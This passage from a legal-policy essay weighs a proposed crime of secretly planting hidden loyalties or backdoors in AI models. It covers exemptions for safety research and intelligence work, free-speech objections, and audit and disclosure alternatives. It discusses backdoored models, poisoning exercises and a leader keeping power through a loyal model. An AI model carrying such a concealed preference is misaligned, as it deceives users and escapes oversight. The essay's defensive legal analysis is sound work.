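The lone engineer hid the preference from everyone, so the draft covers that case without requiring proof of trespass or damage. The paid engineer would be guilty for the same reason, and so would anyone at the favored firm who knowingly paid for the concealment. Unlike wire fraud, the offense doesn't require an intent to obtain money or property, so it would also cover an engineer who planted a political loyalty out of conviction.

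In the case of the executive's secret order, the court wouldn't have to decide whether hiding the change from the board invalidated the chief executive's authority. The engineer who obeyed would be guilty only if they knew about the concealment and intended users to rely on the model without knowing about the preference. An engineer who honestly believed the company would announce the preference would have a defense.

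The law would cover the board's policy because the directors decided that customers shouldn't know about it. Many of the ordinary staff who carried it out would also know that the company hadn't published the preference, but prosecuting a whole team for doing assigned work would be excessive. The law could limit the charge to people who decided on the concealment or helped with it, and protect employees who refused to take part or reported the plan to a regulator.

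The same approach would not criminalize open disagreements. Anthropic told the Pentagon which uses of Claude it wouldn't support, so it could not be guilty of concealing those limits. The drawback is that the offense would not cover a dangerous loyalty that was disclosed. Some other law would be needed to stop a company that openly sold a model designed to help a politician defy election results.

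### Conduct the law should leave alone

Safety researchers plant hidden behaviors in models to learn how to find them. Experiments like the one by Marks and colleagues are easy to exempt because nobody relies on the model for real work, but a blind exercise inside a company is harder to exempt because its value depends on the auditors not knowing. Banerjee and Aarne recommend exercises in which outside firms try to poison frontier models, and these could be crimes under the draft.

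An exception could cover research that a responsible person approved in writing beforehand, if the researchers kept the altered model away from real users and told the auditors afterward. Without written approval, any engineer caught planting a backdoor might call it an experiment. An approval that the chief executive signed in secret shouldn't count, so someone outside the project should hold a copy.

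Most confidential system prompts would be easy to exempt. A bank could privately instruct its assistant to discuss only the bank's accounts, since customers expect that, and wouldn't have to publish the instructions. But if a company's private instructions told a general assistant to recommend one bank whenever users asked for an impartial comparison, the company would have to disclose the preference. A customer who asks a developer to customize a product needs no notice of the change, but people who use the product afterward may need one.

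Developers also have legitimate reasons for secret triggers. A model might quietly give less useful answers to someone who appears to be building a biological weapon, and publishing the trigger would help that person avoid it. The FRONTIER Act would let developers redact information to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms," and the draft needs a similar exception. The exception should require developers to give general notice that such measures exist. Otherwise, they could describe almost any hidden behavior as a safety measure.

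The exception for government work needs the most care. An intelligence agency might reasonably plant a backdoor in a model it expects a hostile service to steal. The CFAA exempts "lawfully authorized" investigative, protective and intelligence activity, but under that wording an official who wanted a personally loyal model could claim lawful authority. A narrower exception could require written approval, notice to the congressional intelligence committees and a ban on hidden loyalties to any individual official. It should also not cover models that the government's own staff or the public would unknowingly rely on.

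### Objections to a new crime

The phrase "advances the interests of a particular person" could seem too vague, because any commercial model advances its maker's interests. If a company trained its model to be polite about its founder and didn't disclose it, some jurors might think a reasonable user would care, while others would dismiss the idea. The Supreme Court has said that a knowledge requirement can make a law less vague, and a company in doubt could publish a notice. But a notice is less helpful for political slant, because developers and their critics often disagree about whether a model is slanted.

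Free speech is a more serious problem for the part of the offense that goes beyond money. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honors because falsehood alone doesn't remove First Amendment protection. The Court distinguished fraud and lies to the government, which cause more definite harm. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), it protected anonymous campaign leaflets. Someone who gives away a model that quietly favors a candidate could argue they are doing much the same thing as the leaflet's author.

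The draft would be safer if it covered only models that a business supplies to customers, or that an employer or public body uses in its work. People in those settings have usually received some assurance about what the model is for, and they rely on it as they wouldn't rely on an anonymous leaflet. This limit would leave out some covert propaganda, but it is probably still worthwhile.

Officials could also use a new criminal law against companies they dislike, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests. The draft requires prosecutors to prove a specific behavior and deliberate concealment, which would make it difficult to convict anyone on suspicion alone. But officials could still investigate, and a search of a company's weights and records can do a lot of damage before any trial.

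Such a law may also be a weak deterrent. Investigators will often fail to find a hidden behavior or connect it to a person, and a leader who expects a loyal model to keep him in power may not fear prison. The law would have more effect on the people he needed to help him. A clear offense would give engineers a reason to refuse that colleagues and lawyers would understand, and in many states it would better protect them from being fired for refusing. That benefit shrinks as AI systems replace the engineers.

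### Audits and disclosure instead

Mandatory audits don't require proof of intent, and they can find weak controls before anyone exploits them. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would undergo an annual audit. The very largest would also hire a licensed verification organization, which would report at least every six months and have access to unredacted records. But these reviews would cover catastrophic risk and the company's own framework, so they could miss a hidden loyalty for the same reason as the Illinois audits.

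Auditors also add to the people a tamperer would have to deceive. At a company with a single owner and mostly automated research, perhaps nobody inside would be entitled to know what the owner had trained a model to do. But an outside auditor would be a protected person under the draft offense, so lying to one would be a crime.

The auditors' independence matters too. Henrys reports that Senator Mark Warner proposed requiring companies to submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency before release. This review might catch a foreign backdoor, but the agency has the conflict of interest that the Foundation for American Innovation wants to avoid by using an independent evaluator.

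A simpler option would be to expand the report that the FRONTIER Act would require with each new model, so that the developer must also name anyone whose interests it has deliberately trained the model to favor. A company that knowingly gave a false answer would break the bill's existing ban on misleading reports. Each day counts as a separate violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, so leaving a false answer online for 90 days could cost up to $90 million. If the company also had to certify the answer to the Commerce Department, a knowing lie could be a crime under § 1001, much as Volkswagen's false statements to regulators were crimes.

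This would be easier to prosecute than the draft offense because the prosecutor could point to a specific false statement. It would work well against directors who approved a secret preference, and against a chief executive who had to sign the report personally. It would do little about a lone engineer, whose employer would sign in good faith, or about a reseller who planted a backdoor in someone else's model without doing enough model training to count as a frontier developer.
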